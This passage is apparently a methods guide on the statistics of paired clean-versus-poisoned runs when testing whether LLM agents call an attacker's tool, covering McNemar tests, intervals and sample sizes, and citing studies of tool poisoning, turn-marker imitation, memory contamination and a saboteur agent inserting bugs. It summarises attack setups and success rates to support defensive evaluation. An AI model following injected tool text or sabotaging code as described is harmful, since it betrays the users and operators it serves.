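If the poison never reached the agent, the tester should rerun or keep the pair depending on the cause. If the tester's own code failed to insert the text, the pair is faulty, and the tester should fix the code and run the pair again. If the product's retriever ranked the attacker's tool too low to make the shortlist, or the agent never opened the poisoned file, the score of zero is a real result and the pair stays in. Dropping such pairs would leave only the tasks on which the poison reached the agent.

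*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), which injected errors into agents' tool use, has sensible rules for pairing runs. The two runs of a pair share the same prompt, loop and temperature. A pair counts if the task has a verifiable answer and neither run ended in an API error, which left 1,085 pairs across seven models. The paper also separately analyzes pairs in which the injected run made at least one call and every call was valid. It labels this analysis descriptive because the selection depends on how the injected run turned out.

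The same study includes a negative control, a comparison in which there should be no effect. In some pairs neither run executed any tool, so the injected error could not have affected the answer. If the language models that grade the answers still mark more mistakes in the runs labelled as injected, something is wrong with the grading. A test of attacker-tool selection could include a similar control, using tasks in which the agent never reads the poisoned output. Both runs should be scored by the same rule, with the clean and poisoned labels hidden.

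### Tasks with several steps

When tool metadata is poisoned, the attacker's text is present from the start and may influence the agent's first call. Longer tasks are harder to compare because the clean and poisoned runs can diverge. For example, an agent planning a trip might read a web page at its third step, with the attacker's text included only in the poisoned run. If the agent then calls `city_guide` in the poisoned run and `place_lookup` in the clean one, every step from the fourth onward starts from different information, and by the tenth the agent may be working on a different problem in each run.

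These later differences between the runs are consequences of the poison, so they don't invalidate the pair. The tester can measure the total effect of the attacker's text, including its indirect effects, by comparing whether the agent called the attacker's tool at any point in each run. But the tester can't treat step seven of the clean run as a control for step seven of the poisoned run, because by then the runs differ in more than the attacker's text.

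To measure the immediate effect, a tester can look at the first decision after the text arrives. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting harmful changes in an agent's memory, uses paired replays of the rest of a run to measure two kinds of drift separately. "Action drift" records whether the next executable decision differs in its tool, arguments or structure. "Outcome drift" covers the effects on security and on the task over the remaining steps. Only the tool component of action drift is relevant to attacker-tool selection.

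Looking at the first decision works only if the two runs have the same history up to that point. Kale and Vishwanath checked this by replaying the tool calls from a clean run in an environment that contained the attacker's text. This gave them the prompt the model would have received if it had behaved exactly as in the clean run but had read the poisoned output. They compared this prompt with the one from the actual attacked run, and the two were identical token for token in 85–89% of pairs. The check covered four of the six models and a quarter of the combinations of user task and attacker task.

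So in most pairs, separately collected runs match when the injected text arrives. In the remaining 11–15%, the runs had presumably diverged earlier, possibly by chance, since the agents ran at temperature 1, or because earlier injected text had already changed what the agent did. A tester can get a match in every pair by pausing the run just before the text arrives and continuing it twice, once with each version of the output. However, this measures the response to the poison only in situations that a clean run reaches, and some attacks may work by first leading the agent into an unusual one.

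Whole conversations can be paired too. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents that give financial advice, using 23-turn dialogues with ten users. Each user had a clean session and a contaminated one, in which the tools returned manipulated risk scores and slanted headlines, among other changes. Both sessions used the same user messages, taken from real dialogues, but each had its own memory. Fixed messages keep the user's side constant but make the test somewhat less realistic, because a real user might have objected to a risky suggestion.

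In the contaminated sessions, 65–93% of turns included a recommendation too risky for the user's stated preferences. (A later version of the work, *Sell Me This Stock*, gives 65–99% for eight models.) Even in the clean sessions, the agents made such recommendations in 46–78% of turns, partly because they had only ten stocks to choose from.

Contaminated data can influence a later turn directly, through what the tools return at that turn, or indirectly, through what the agent saved in memory earlier. Wu and colleagues varied these two routes independently for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the tools were contaminated but the memory was identical to the clean session's, 94.8% of turns contained an unsuitable recommendation, about the same as the 92.6% under the full attack. The direct route alone was therefore enough to produce the full rate of unsuitable recommendations.

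The evidence for the indirect route is weaker. Wu and colleagues also measured how much the recommendations differed between paired sessions. This "drift" averaged 0.384 under the full attack and 0.186 when only the memory was contaminated. But when they repeated clean sessions on models reached through an API, as Claude was, the drift between two clean sessions was between 0.174 and 0.230. The memory-only figure is within that range, so it may reflect only ordinary variation between two runs of the same conversation.

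## How are the four possible outcomes of a pair read?

Once both runs of a pair have a yes-or-no score, the pair can turn out in only four ways. The agent calls the attacker's tool in both runs, only in the poisoned run, only in the clean run, or in neither. A two-by-two table counts the pairs of each kind. This one shows the invented test of 100 tasks from the previous section, with a plainly described version of the attacker's tool in the clean runs:

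| | Poisoned run: called | Poisoned run: not called | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean run: called** | 12 | 3 (*c*) | 15 |
| **Clean run: not called** | 23 (*b*) | 62 | 85 |
| **Total** | 35 | 65 | 100 |

A pair is concordant if its two runs have the same outcome and discordant if they differ. Here 74 pairs are concordant (12 + 62) and 26 are discordant (23 + 3).

The two selection rates come from the totals. Write *a* for the 12 pairs with a call in both runs:

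- clean rate = (*a* + *c*)/*n* = (12 + 3)/100 = 15%
- poisoned rate = (*a* + *b*)/*n* = (12 + 23)/100 = 35%
- paired difference = (*a* + *b*)/*n* − (*a* + *c*)/*n* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (23 − 3)/100 = 20 points

The 74 concordant pairs cancel out of the difference but still count towards *n*. If the tester added 100 tasks for which the attacker's tool was useless, so that the agent never called it, *b* and *c* would stay at 23 and 3, and the difference would fall from 20 points to 10. Including many such tasks in a benchmark can therefore make an attack look weak.

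The four counts can't be recovered from the two rates. Rates of 15% and 35% could also come from a test with *b* = 20 and *c* = 0, or from one with *b* = 35 and *c* = 15. A paper that publishes only the two rates therefore leaves out information that the tester had, and printing all four counts takes almost no effort.

### What each cell supports

The poison may have influenced the 23 pairs with a call only in the poisoned run, but some of these pairs might have differed by chance even with identical text in both runs. The logs can show where the two runs in a pair first diverged. If the poison is in a tool's output and the runs diverged before that output arrived, something other than the poison caused the first difference.

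In 3 pairs, the agent called the attacker's tool in the clean run but not in the poisoned run. This could be due to chance, or the altered text may have made the agent suspicious, which is sometimes evident from the log. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a response as a refusal only if the agent explicitly identifies the instructions as malicious or suspicious.

A third possibility is that the poison disrupted the task, so the agent never reached the point of choosing. It helps to record whether the agent finished the user's task, as *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) does alongside calls to malicious tools. An agent that finishes the task with another tool probably just chose differently. One that doesn't finish may have refused or got stuck, and someone has to read the log to find out which.

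Output limits are an easily overlooked kind of disruption. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a tool's output imitates the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. They counted an attack as failed if the model reached its output limit before requesting a tool. Seed-OSS-36B reached a limit of 1,536 tokens in 11.8% of runs in one condition, so they raised its limit to 4,096. If poisoned text made an agent write more, a tight limit could move pairs from the 12 to the 3, or from the 23 to the 62, and the attack would look weaker than it was.

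The 12 pairs with a call in both runs show that the tool was attractive without the poison. They can't show that the poison had no effect on those tasks, because the clean run already scored "yes" and the poisoned run can't score higher. Suppose the agent would call the tool in 60% of clean reruns of a task and 95% of poisoned ones. One run of each would most likely give two calls, and the pair would not reveal the increase.

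A limit of this kind seems to have misled Deng and colleagues (2026). The markers that Zhan and colleagues examined can reach a model as special tokens or as ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. Deng and colleagues had compared the two on Qwen3-8B and concluded that the special tokens didn't matter, because the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool moved only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues made the same comparison but counted successful attacks, and the success rate on that model fell by 54 percentage points. In the earlier sample, the probability was above 99% in every case, which was too close to its limit to show the change.

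The 62 pairs without a call don't prove that the agent resisted the attack either. The tool may have been irrelevant to the task, or a retriever may have left it off the shortlist. The agent may have done what the attacker wanted with a legitimate tool, as in the attacks of Li and colleagues. An agent that ignores one wording may also follow another. Zhan and colleagues tested a defence on Llama-3.1 against six variants of the attack fixed in advance, and the best variant succeeded in 52.8% of cases. When they searched through more than 100 variants, the best one succeeded in 92.2%.

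### Net and gross influence

The paired difference is a net figure, the pairs that moved towards the attacker's tool minus the pairs that moved away from it. The gross figure, *b* + *c*, counts every pair whose outcome differed. Two agents can have the same net figure and very different gross ones:

| | Both | Only poisoned (*b*) | Only clean (*c*) | Neither | Clean rate | Poisoned rate | Net | Gross |
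|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 23 | 3 | 62 | 15% | 35% | 20 | 26 |
| Agent B | 12 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 32% | 52% | 20 | 60 |

Nearly all of Agent A's changes in choice were towards the attacker's tool. Agent B's choices changed in 60 of the 100 tasks, and a third of those changes were away from the attacker's tool. The poisoned wording may make Agent B more likely to choose that tool on some kinds of task and less likely on others, or Agent B's choices may be erratic.

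If the choices are stable, an attacker who learned which wording works on which tasks could use the plain description for some and the poisoned one for the rest. This would raise the number of selections only from 35 to 38 for Agent A, but from 52 to 72 for Agent B.

Large gross changes behind small net ones do occur. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, tested a chain of language model agents that write code together. In the control runs every agent had an ordinary role. In the malicious runs the role description of one agent, the engineer, told it to insert subtle bugs. The outcome was whether the final code passed its tests, so this is not a study of tool choice, but the table works in the same way. Some set-ups also had an agent at the end of the chain that corrected mistakes. These are four of the results, each on the same 164 programming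 problems:

| Model and set-up | Solved only in the control run | Solved only in the malicious run | Net loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, simplified prompts, no correction | 88 | 0 | 53.7 points |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B, original prompts, no correction | 3 | 3 | 0 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, original prompts, with correction | 9 | 8 | 0.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B, original prompts, no correction | 16 | 32 | −9.8 points |

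For the largest model, every result that changed went from solved to unsolved, so the net and gross changes are the same. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the share of problems solved barely changed (57.9% against 57.3%), although the result changed on 17 problems, about one in ten. Gemma 3 4B solved more problems with a saboteur in the chain than without one. McAllister and colleagues suggest that the more detailed malicious role description kept this small model focused on writing code. Testing an equally detailed but harmless role description would have been a good way to check this.

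### Other papers use *b* and *c* differently

McAllister and colleagues use *b* for problems solved only in the control run, whereas *b* here counts pairs in which the agent calls the attacker's tool only in the poisoned run. The "yes" is therefore in the opposite run. But solving a problem is good for the user and calling the attacker's tool is bad, so in both cases *b* counts the pairs in which the bad outcome occurs only under attack. Zhan and colleagues use *b* for cases in which only the first of two conditions succeeds, so its meaning depends on which condition they name first.

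Papers outside AI are no more consistent about what each letter counts. In *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, *B* counts pairs in which the outcome occurs only without the treatment. In *Biostatistics*, a guide to reading such tables, *b* counts the 37 patients who could walk more than 500 metres only after surgery, and *c* counts the 20 who could do so only before it.

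Swapping the letters reverses the sign of the difference, but a two-sided significance test gives the same result either way, so the mistake has to be caught by checking the difference against the two rates. In the surgery example, 51.3% of the 156 patients could walk that far afterwards and 40.4% beforehand, a rise of 10.9 points, which matches (37 − 20)/156. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) uses a safer notation, with *n*₁₂ for pairs with a success in the first condition and a failure in the second, and *n*₂₁ for the reverse. If the clean run is the first condition and a call counts as a success, *b* here is *n*₂₁ in that notation.

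### When is *b*/*n* the share of tasks that the poison changed?

It is tempting to read *b*/*n* = 23% as the share of tasks in which the poison drew the agent to the attacker's tool. Whether this is right depends on what the agent would have done under each version of the task. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes. Write *Y*(clean) and *Y*(poisoned) for them, with 1 for a call and 0 for none, and suppose for now that both are fixed for each task. Then there are four types of task:

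| Type of task | *Y*(clean) | *Y*(poisoned) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the tool either way | 1 | 1 |
| The poison draws the agent to the tool | 0 | 1 |
| The poison puts the agent off the tool | 1 | 0 |
| The agent calls the tool in neither case | 0 | 0 |

Most experiments reveal only one of the two outcomes for each subject. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website that shows some users an old page and others a new one, and half of each group clicks. The new page may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. This kind of experiment cannot distinguish the two cases, however many users it includes.

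The rates do set limits, however. If *p*₁ is the rate with the treatment, *p*₀ is the rate without it, and π is the share of subjects whom the treatment changes from 0 to 1, then, as Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, explain,

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ π ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

Suppose a tester ran the poisoned and clean versions on separate random sets of tasks, and the agent selected the attacker's tool in 35% of the poisoned tasks and 15% of the clean ones. Sampling error aside, the poison would draw the agent to the tool in between 20% and 35% of tasks. The figure would be exactly 20% if the poison never deterred the agent from selecting the tool, but that is a risky assumption because the text of an attack can arouse suspicion.

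A paired test gives both outcomes for every task. The closest equivalent in medicine is a crossover study, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. Even there, researchers can observe individual effects only under strong assumptions, according to *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*. But a tester can restore an agent, unlike a patient, to its starting state, so that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

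Restoring the state does not guarantee that the agent would make the same choice again. If it always would, the four cells of the table correspond to the four types of task, and the poison drew the agent to the tool in exactly 23 of these 100 tasks. But an agent that ignored the poison and called the tool in a random half of its runs would, on average, produce 25 of 100 pairs in each cell. A tester who read *b*/*n* as before would conclude that the poison had drawn the agent to the tool on a quarter of the tasks, even though it had no effect. Real agents fall between these two cases. Zhan and colleagues found that 0.8% to 23.7% of outcomes changed between identical runs, even at temperature 0.

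The paired difference, (*b* − *c*)/*n*, estimates the average change in the probability of a call, whether or not the agent's choices are stable. If the agent calls the tool on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ in a clean run and *q*ᵢ in an independent poisoned run, then the expected value of *b* is the sum of *q*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and that of *c* is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the products *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ and leaves the sum of *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. Dividing by *n* gives the average change.

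### More than two outcomes

"Did not call the attacker's tool" covers several quite different kinds of behaviour. The agent may have used a legitimate tool, asked the user a question, or made no call at all. A larger table keeps these apart. The one below splits up the same 100 pairs, again with invented numbers:

| Clean run ↓ / Poisoned run → | Attacker's tool | Legitimate tool | Clarification | No call | Total |
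|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's tool** | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| **Legitimate tool** | 20 | 38 | 4 | 10 | 72 |
| **Clarification** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| **No call** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | 35 | 40 | 8 | 17 | 100 |

The first row and the first column hold the 12, the 23 (20 + 2 + 1) and the 3 (1 + 1 + 1). The other nine cells add up to 62. The agent did the same kind of thing in both runs in only 46 of those 62 pairs, although the two-by-two table makes it look as if the poison had made no difference in any of them. In another 14, the agent used a legitimate tool in the clean run but asked a question or made no call in the poisoned one.

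The totals show a similar pattern. Use of the attacker's tool rose by 20 points, while use of legitimate tools fell by 32. Most of the remaining 12 points went to runs with no call, which rose from 6 to 17. A user of this agent would notice that it often failed to do its job, but the yes-or-no score would not record this.

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends the McNemar test, the usual test for pairs with two outcomes, to tables like this one. It compares the row totals with the column totals to check whether each outcome is equally common in clean and poisoned runs. Like the paired difference, it detects only net changes. If ten pairs moved from a legitimate tool to a clarification and ten others moved the opposite way, the totals would stay the same and the test would detect neither change.

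A run can also contain more than one of these events, so the tester needs an order of priority. The table above counts a run under the attacker's tool if the agent requested that tool at any point, even if it also used a legitimate one. This rule would rarely matter in the main experiments of Zhan and colleagues, because the agent called only the attacker's tool in at least 97.5% of successful attacks. However, in those experiments they scored only the model's first output after it read the poisoned text. An agent has more chances to call both tools in a longer run, and the tester may want a separate category for runs where the attack succeeded and the user still got an answer from a legitimate tool.

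## When do discordant pairs show more than chance?

In 23 pairs from the invented test of 100 tasks, the agent called the attacker's tool only in the poisoned run, and in 3 pairs it did so only in the clean run. Some pairs would differ even with identical text, so a significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 3.

### Discordant pairs as coin tosses

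Suppose the poison doesn't change the overall selection rate. Pairs with a call in both runs raise the clean and poisoned rates equally, so a call only in the poisoned run must be just as likely as a call only in the clean run. A pair that we know to be discordant is then equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. With *m* = *b* + *c* discordant pairs, *b* follows a binomial distribution:

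P(*b* = *k*) = C(*m*, *k*) / 2^*m*

C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of *m*. The argument also holds only if the pairs are independent, which ten rewordings of one task would not be.

In the example, *m* = 26, and 26 tosses can come out in 2^26 = 67,108,864 ways. Three or fewer pairs fall on the clean side in 1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,952 of those ways, which gives a probability of 0.000044. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided exact McNemar test doubles this to get a *p*-value of 0.000088. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven in about one of every 11,000 sets of 26 tosses.

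The *p*-value is not the probability that the poison had no effect. It reflects only the net effect, so a 30 to 30 split of the discordant pairs would give *p* = 1.

### The chi-squared version and where it fails

The test goes back to McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, which gave two formulas for judging such differences and pointed out that one has a chi-squared equivalent. Each discordant pair adds +1 or −1 to *b* − *c*. If both are equally likely, *b* − *c* has a mean of 0 and a variance of *b* + *c*, so

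χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 20² / 26 = 15.4

For large counts, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when there is no effect. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A value of 15.4 gives *p* = 0.00009, the same *p*-value as the exact test to one significant figure.

The approximation gets worse as the discordant pairs run out. This is clearest when all of them go the same way:

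| Discordant pairs, all one way | Exact *p* | Chi-squared *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.014 |

Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, yet the chi-squared version calls four one-way pairs significant. With the exact test, five are not enough and six are, whether the test had 10 tasks or 10,000. (None of this applies if the clean list left out the attacker's tool.)

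### Which version to use

The exact test, by contrast, is too cautious. It can produce only a few *p*-values, and often none is just below 5%. With eight discordant pairs, an 8–0 split gives *p* = 0.008 and a 7–1 split gives 0.070. A tester who works at the 5% level will therefore claim an effect only after an 8–0 or 0–8 split, which chance produces 0.8% of the time. This keeps the false-alarm rate well below 5% but makes real effects easier to miss.

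The mid-*p* version adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of more extreme results. In the two-sided test, this equals the exact *p*-value minus the probability of the observed split. For the 7–1 split, that is 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039. Mid-*p* is attractive because, when there is no effect, its values average 0.5 and are spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1, as ideal *p*-values would be, according to 2018 teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

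Halving a probability can produce too many false alarms for a fixed number of discordant pairs. With eight such pairs, the mid-*p* test counts both 7–1 and 8–0 splits as significant, and chance produces one or the other 7.0% of the time. But the number of discordant pairs varies from one test to the next, and the tester cares about the false-alarm rate across all tests.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated that overall rate for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, no true difference and a 5% significance level. They also applied the tests to a real study of airway problems in 21 children before and after stem cell transplants, in which the discordant pairs split 7–1. The continuity correction in the last row, an old adjustment, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring.

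| Version | *p* for 23 against 3 | *p* for 7 against 1 | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00009 | 0.070 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-*p* | 0.00005 | 0.039 | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Chi-squared | 0.00009 | 0.034 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.0002 | 0.077 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The mid-*p* test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%. The plain chi-squared test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but only slightly. The average rates are probably lower than in real studies, because many of the scenarios had selection rates close to 0 or 1. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-*p* test in any situation, and the plain chi-squared test if small but frequent excesses over 5% are acceptable. They advise against the exact test and the continuity correction. An exact unconditional test, which also uses the concordant pairs,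 performed about as well as mid-*p* but is much harder to compute.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, still uses the two versions of the test that Fagerland and colleagues reject. It applies the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected one above. By contrast, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares programs that label articles, switches from chi-squared to mid-*p* below 20 discordant pairs.

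The library also offers a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to the exact McNemar test, because a concordant pair's difference is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing. If the program samples the flips instead of listing them all, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(number of samples + 1), so 10,000 samples cannot produce a value as low as 0.00009.

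I think the exact test is still defensible, because it guarantees a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%, which the mid-*p* test does not. That guarantee is useful when a vendor is likely to dispute the result. Zhan and colleagues set a stricter standard by running each configuration three to five times and counting a gap as established only if an exact paired test was significant in every run. Testers should choose a version of the test before seeing the counts, because a 7–1 split is significant under only two of the four versions.

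### No discordant pairs at all

If the two runs agree in every pair, the chi-squared formula becomes 0/0, and the exact test has no discordant pairs to work with. Some software then returns *p* = 1, a convention that Fagerland and colleagues also adopted for the chi-squared versions. This value does not prove that the poison has no effect.

Suppose that none of 100 pairs had a call only in the poisoned run. If the true share of such pairs were *x*, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − *x*)^100, which falls to 5% at about *x* = 0.03. A true rate of about 3%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, is therefore still compatible with the result. When none of *n* pairs is of this kind, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so it would be 0.3% for 1,000 pairs.

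### How large is the difference?

The formulas for *p* contain *b* and *c* but not *n*. A split of 23 to 3 gives *p* = 0.00009 whether the test has 100 tasks or 10,000, but the poison raises the selection rate by 20 percentage points in the smaller test and 0.2 in the larger. A report also needs the paired difference and an interval around it, because the *p*-value measures only how hard the imbalance is to explain by chance.

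The simple 95% interval uses the standard error

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(26 − 4) / 100 = 0.047

The interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about 0.11 to 0.29. This simple method works for the example but is unreliable in general. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved confidence intervals for the difference between binomial proportions*, calculated how often ten kinds of interval contain the true difference, using 9,100 combinations of sample size and probabilities with 10 to 100 pairs. The simple 95% interval contained it only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. Much of this shortfall comes from tests without discordant pairs, where the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval can also exceed 100%. If 98 of 100 pairs are discordant in the same direction, its upper limit is 100.7%.

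One of the better methods in that comparison starts with a separate interval for each selection rate. Newcombe uses Wilson intervals, which behave well in small samples. In the example they are 26.4% to 44.7% for the poisoned rate and 9.3% to 23.3% for the clean rate. The lower limit of the difference depends on how far the poisoned rate could fall (8.6 points) and how far the clean rate could rise (8.3 points). Because the runs are paired, the method also allows for the correlation between their outcomes, here 0.37 after a small correction:

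√(8.6² − 2 × 0.37 × 8.6 × 8.3 + 8.3²) = 9.5 points

The lower limit is therefore 20 − 9.5 = 10.5 points, and the matching calculation gives an upper limit of 29.3 points. Intervals made this way contained the true difference 96.7% of the time on average and 90.3% in the worst case.

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, tests every possible value of the true difference and keeps those the test does not reject. For the example, this gives an interval of 11.0 to 29.8 points. When *b* and *c* are both zero, the limits are ±*z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 100 pairs, that is ±3.7 points, which reflects the uncertainty much better than an interval of 0 to 0.

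| Method | 95% interval, *b* = 23, *c* = 3, *n* = 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple | 10.8 to 29.2 points |
| Newcombe | 10.5 to 29.3 points |
| Tango | 11.0 to 29.8 points |

When the true difference is zero, the calculation in Tango reduces to the chi-squared McNemar test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant. The interval can disagree with the exact test, however. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a statistics software guide, works through a made-up drug trial with 46 patients, in which the discordant pairs split 15 to 6. The Tango interval runs from 0.04 to 37.7 points, just excluding zero. The chi-squared test gives *p* = 0.0495, but the exact test gives 0.078. Reporting an exact *p*-value next to this interval may therefore occasionally confuse readers.

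### The conditional odds ratio

Another measure of effect is *b*/*c*, which is 23/3 = 7.7 in the example. Among the tasks where the two runs disagreed, the call came from the poisoned run 7.7 times as often as from the clean run. Across all tasks, calls were only 2.3 times as common in the poisoned runs, with the selection rate rising from 15% to 35%.

The name "conditional odds ratio" comes from a model in which the poison multiplies the odds of a call by the same factor ψ on every task. If the probability of a call is *p* in the clean run and *q* in the poisoned run, then

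*q*/(1 − *q*) = ψ × *p*/(1 − *p*), and so *q*(1 − *p*) = ψ × *p*(1 − *q*)

If the runs are independent, a task adds to *b* with probability *q*(1 − *p*) and to *c* with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The ratio *b*/*c* therefore estimates ψ, even if the tool is called far more often on some tasks than on others.

An interval for the ratio *b*/*c* comes from an interval for *b*/(*b* + *c*), the share of discordant pairs with the call in the poisoned run. The share is 23/26 = 88%, and its Wilson interval is 71% to 96%. Converting these limits to odds gives an interval for the ratio from 0.71/0.29 = 2.5 to 0.96/0.04 = 24. This interval is wide mainly because *c* is only 3. If one of the 23 pairs had instead had the call in the clean run, the estimated ratio would have dropped from 7.7 to 5.5.

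When *c* = 0, the odds ratio is infinite and its confidence interval has no upper limit. The lower limit can be very low. With six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, the exact lower limit is about 1.2. The paired difference avoids this problem, so it is the better headline figure. Like the *p*-value, the odds ratio also ignores the total number of tasks. With the same discordant pairs, it is 7.7 whether the test had 100 tasks or 10,000.

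Selection rates alone can show that a large difference is statistically significant, but they don't determine the odds ratio. In *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026), agents faced the same attack in 728 matched scenarios, once during ordinary work and once after asking the user to clarify the request. Both conditions were attacked, so this is not a clean and poisoned comparison, but the arithmetic is the same. For OpenAI's o3, the attack succeeded in 1.8% of scenarios in the first condition and 34.0% in the second. If both rates cover all 728 scenarios, these are roughly 13 and 248 successes. The attack therefore succeeded only in the first condition in at most 13 scenarios, and only in the second in at least 235. This difference would be significant under any version of the McNemar test. But the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 19, if the attack succeeded in both conditions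 in none of the 13 scenarios, to infinite, if it did so in all 13.

### When is a one-sided test fair?

A one-sided exact test counts only increases in the selection rate as evidence, so its *p*-value doesn't double the tail probability. For the example, the one-sided *p*-value is 0.00004. In a small test, the choice between one-sided and two-sided can decide whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. If there are five discordant pairs and the agent selects the attacker's tool only in the poisoned run of each, the two-sided *p*-value is 0.0625 and the one-sided *p*-value is 0.031.

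A one-sided test is valid only if the tester chose its direction before seeing any results. Choosing the direction after seeing the counts can raise the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test to as much as 10%, because a large enough difference in either direction would then count as a finding.

A tester who commits to one direction must also give up any claim about the other. In the coding experiment of McAllister and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B solved 32 problems only with a saboteur in the chain and 16 only without one. The two-sided chi-squared test gives *p* = 0.02. A one-sided test for harm would give about 0.99, and the tester could report only that they found no harm. This was one of several settings in the study, so the 0.02 is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be alone. Poisoned tool descriptions can backfire too, so the two-sided test is usually the safer choice. A one-sided test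 suits a narrower question, such as whether to block a release if the attack raises the selection rate.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

Suppose another test of 100 tasks has *b* = 8 and *c* = 3. The difference is not significant (exact test, *p* = 0.23), but the paired difference is 5 points, with a 95% Tango interval from −1.7 to 12.5 points. The poison may do nothing, or it may add a call to the attacker's tool in one task out of eight, so this test does not show that the agent resisted the attack.

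Evidence of a negligible effect requires a different test. Before running anything, the tester chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest change that would not matter in practice. The starting assumption is now that the effect is at least as large as δ, and the data have to overturn it. Newcombe describes doing this with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on its own side.)

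If only an increase matters, a tester can check the upper limit alone. Medical researchers use the corresponding design, called a non-inferiority test, to check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than the margin. These tests often use the same calculation as the Tango interval, as *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* explains, in which case the test and the interval always agree. Both use only pairs with two observed outcomes.

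With a margin of 5 points, four invented results would read as follows:

| *b* | *c* | *n* | Exact *p* | 90% interval, in points | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3 | 100 | 0.00009 | 12.5 to 28.1 | An increase larger than the margin |
| 23 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.1 to 0.3 | A real increase, but negligible |
| 8 | 3 | 100 | 0.23 | −0.5 to 11.1 | Undecided |
| 12 | 10 | 400 | 0.83 | −1.5 to 2.6 | Any change is negligible |

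The last two rows both have a non-significant *p*-value, but only the last supports the claim that the attack made little difference. An effect can be both statistically significant and negligible, as in the second row.

The margin depends on what a call can do. An operator might accept 5 extra calls per 100 tasks if the attacker's tool returns slightly worse data on opening hours, but not even 1 per 100 if it can read customer records. Smaller margins need more pairs. Even if every pair is concordant, the formula in Tango requires more than *z*²(1 − δ)/δ pairs, with *z* = 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. That is 25 pairs for a margin of 10 points, 52 for 5 points, 133 for 2 points and 268 for 1 point. A test of 100 tasks therefore cannot establish a 2-point margin by this method.

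## How much precision does pairing add, and how many tasks are needed?

If a tester repeated the 100-task test with new, similar tasks, the difference between the poisoned and clean selection rates would probably not be exactly 20 points again. The standard error measures how much that difference would vary. Running the clean and poisoned versions on the same tasks usually gives a smaller standard error than running them on two separate sets, but in attack tests the reduction can shrink to zero.

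### The variance of the paired difference

For each task, let *D* = *Y*(poisoned) − *Y*(clean), which is 1, 0 or −1. The paired difference is the average of *D* over *n* tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from some larger collection, the variance of that average is

[Var *Y*(poisoned) + Var *Y*(clean) − 2 Cov(*Y*(poisoned), *Y*(clean))] / *n*

With separate random sets of *n* tasks for the clean and poisoned runs, the outcomes in one set tell us nothing about those in the other, so the covariance drops out:

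[Var *Y*(poisoned) + Var *Y*(clean)] / *n*

Pairing therefore lowers the variance by twice the covariance, divided by *n*. The covariance is the share of tasks with a call in both runs, minus the share we would expect if the two runs were unrelated. In the example:

- Var *Y*(poisoned) = 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275
- Var *Y*(clean) = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275
- Cov = 0.12 − 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0675

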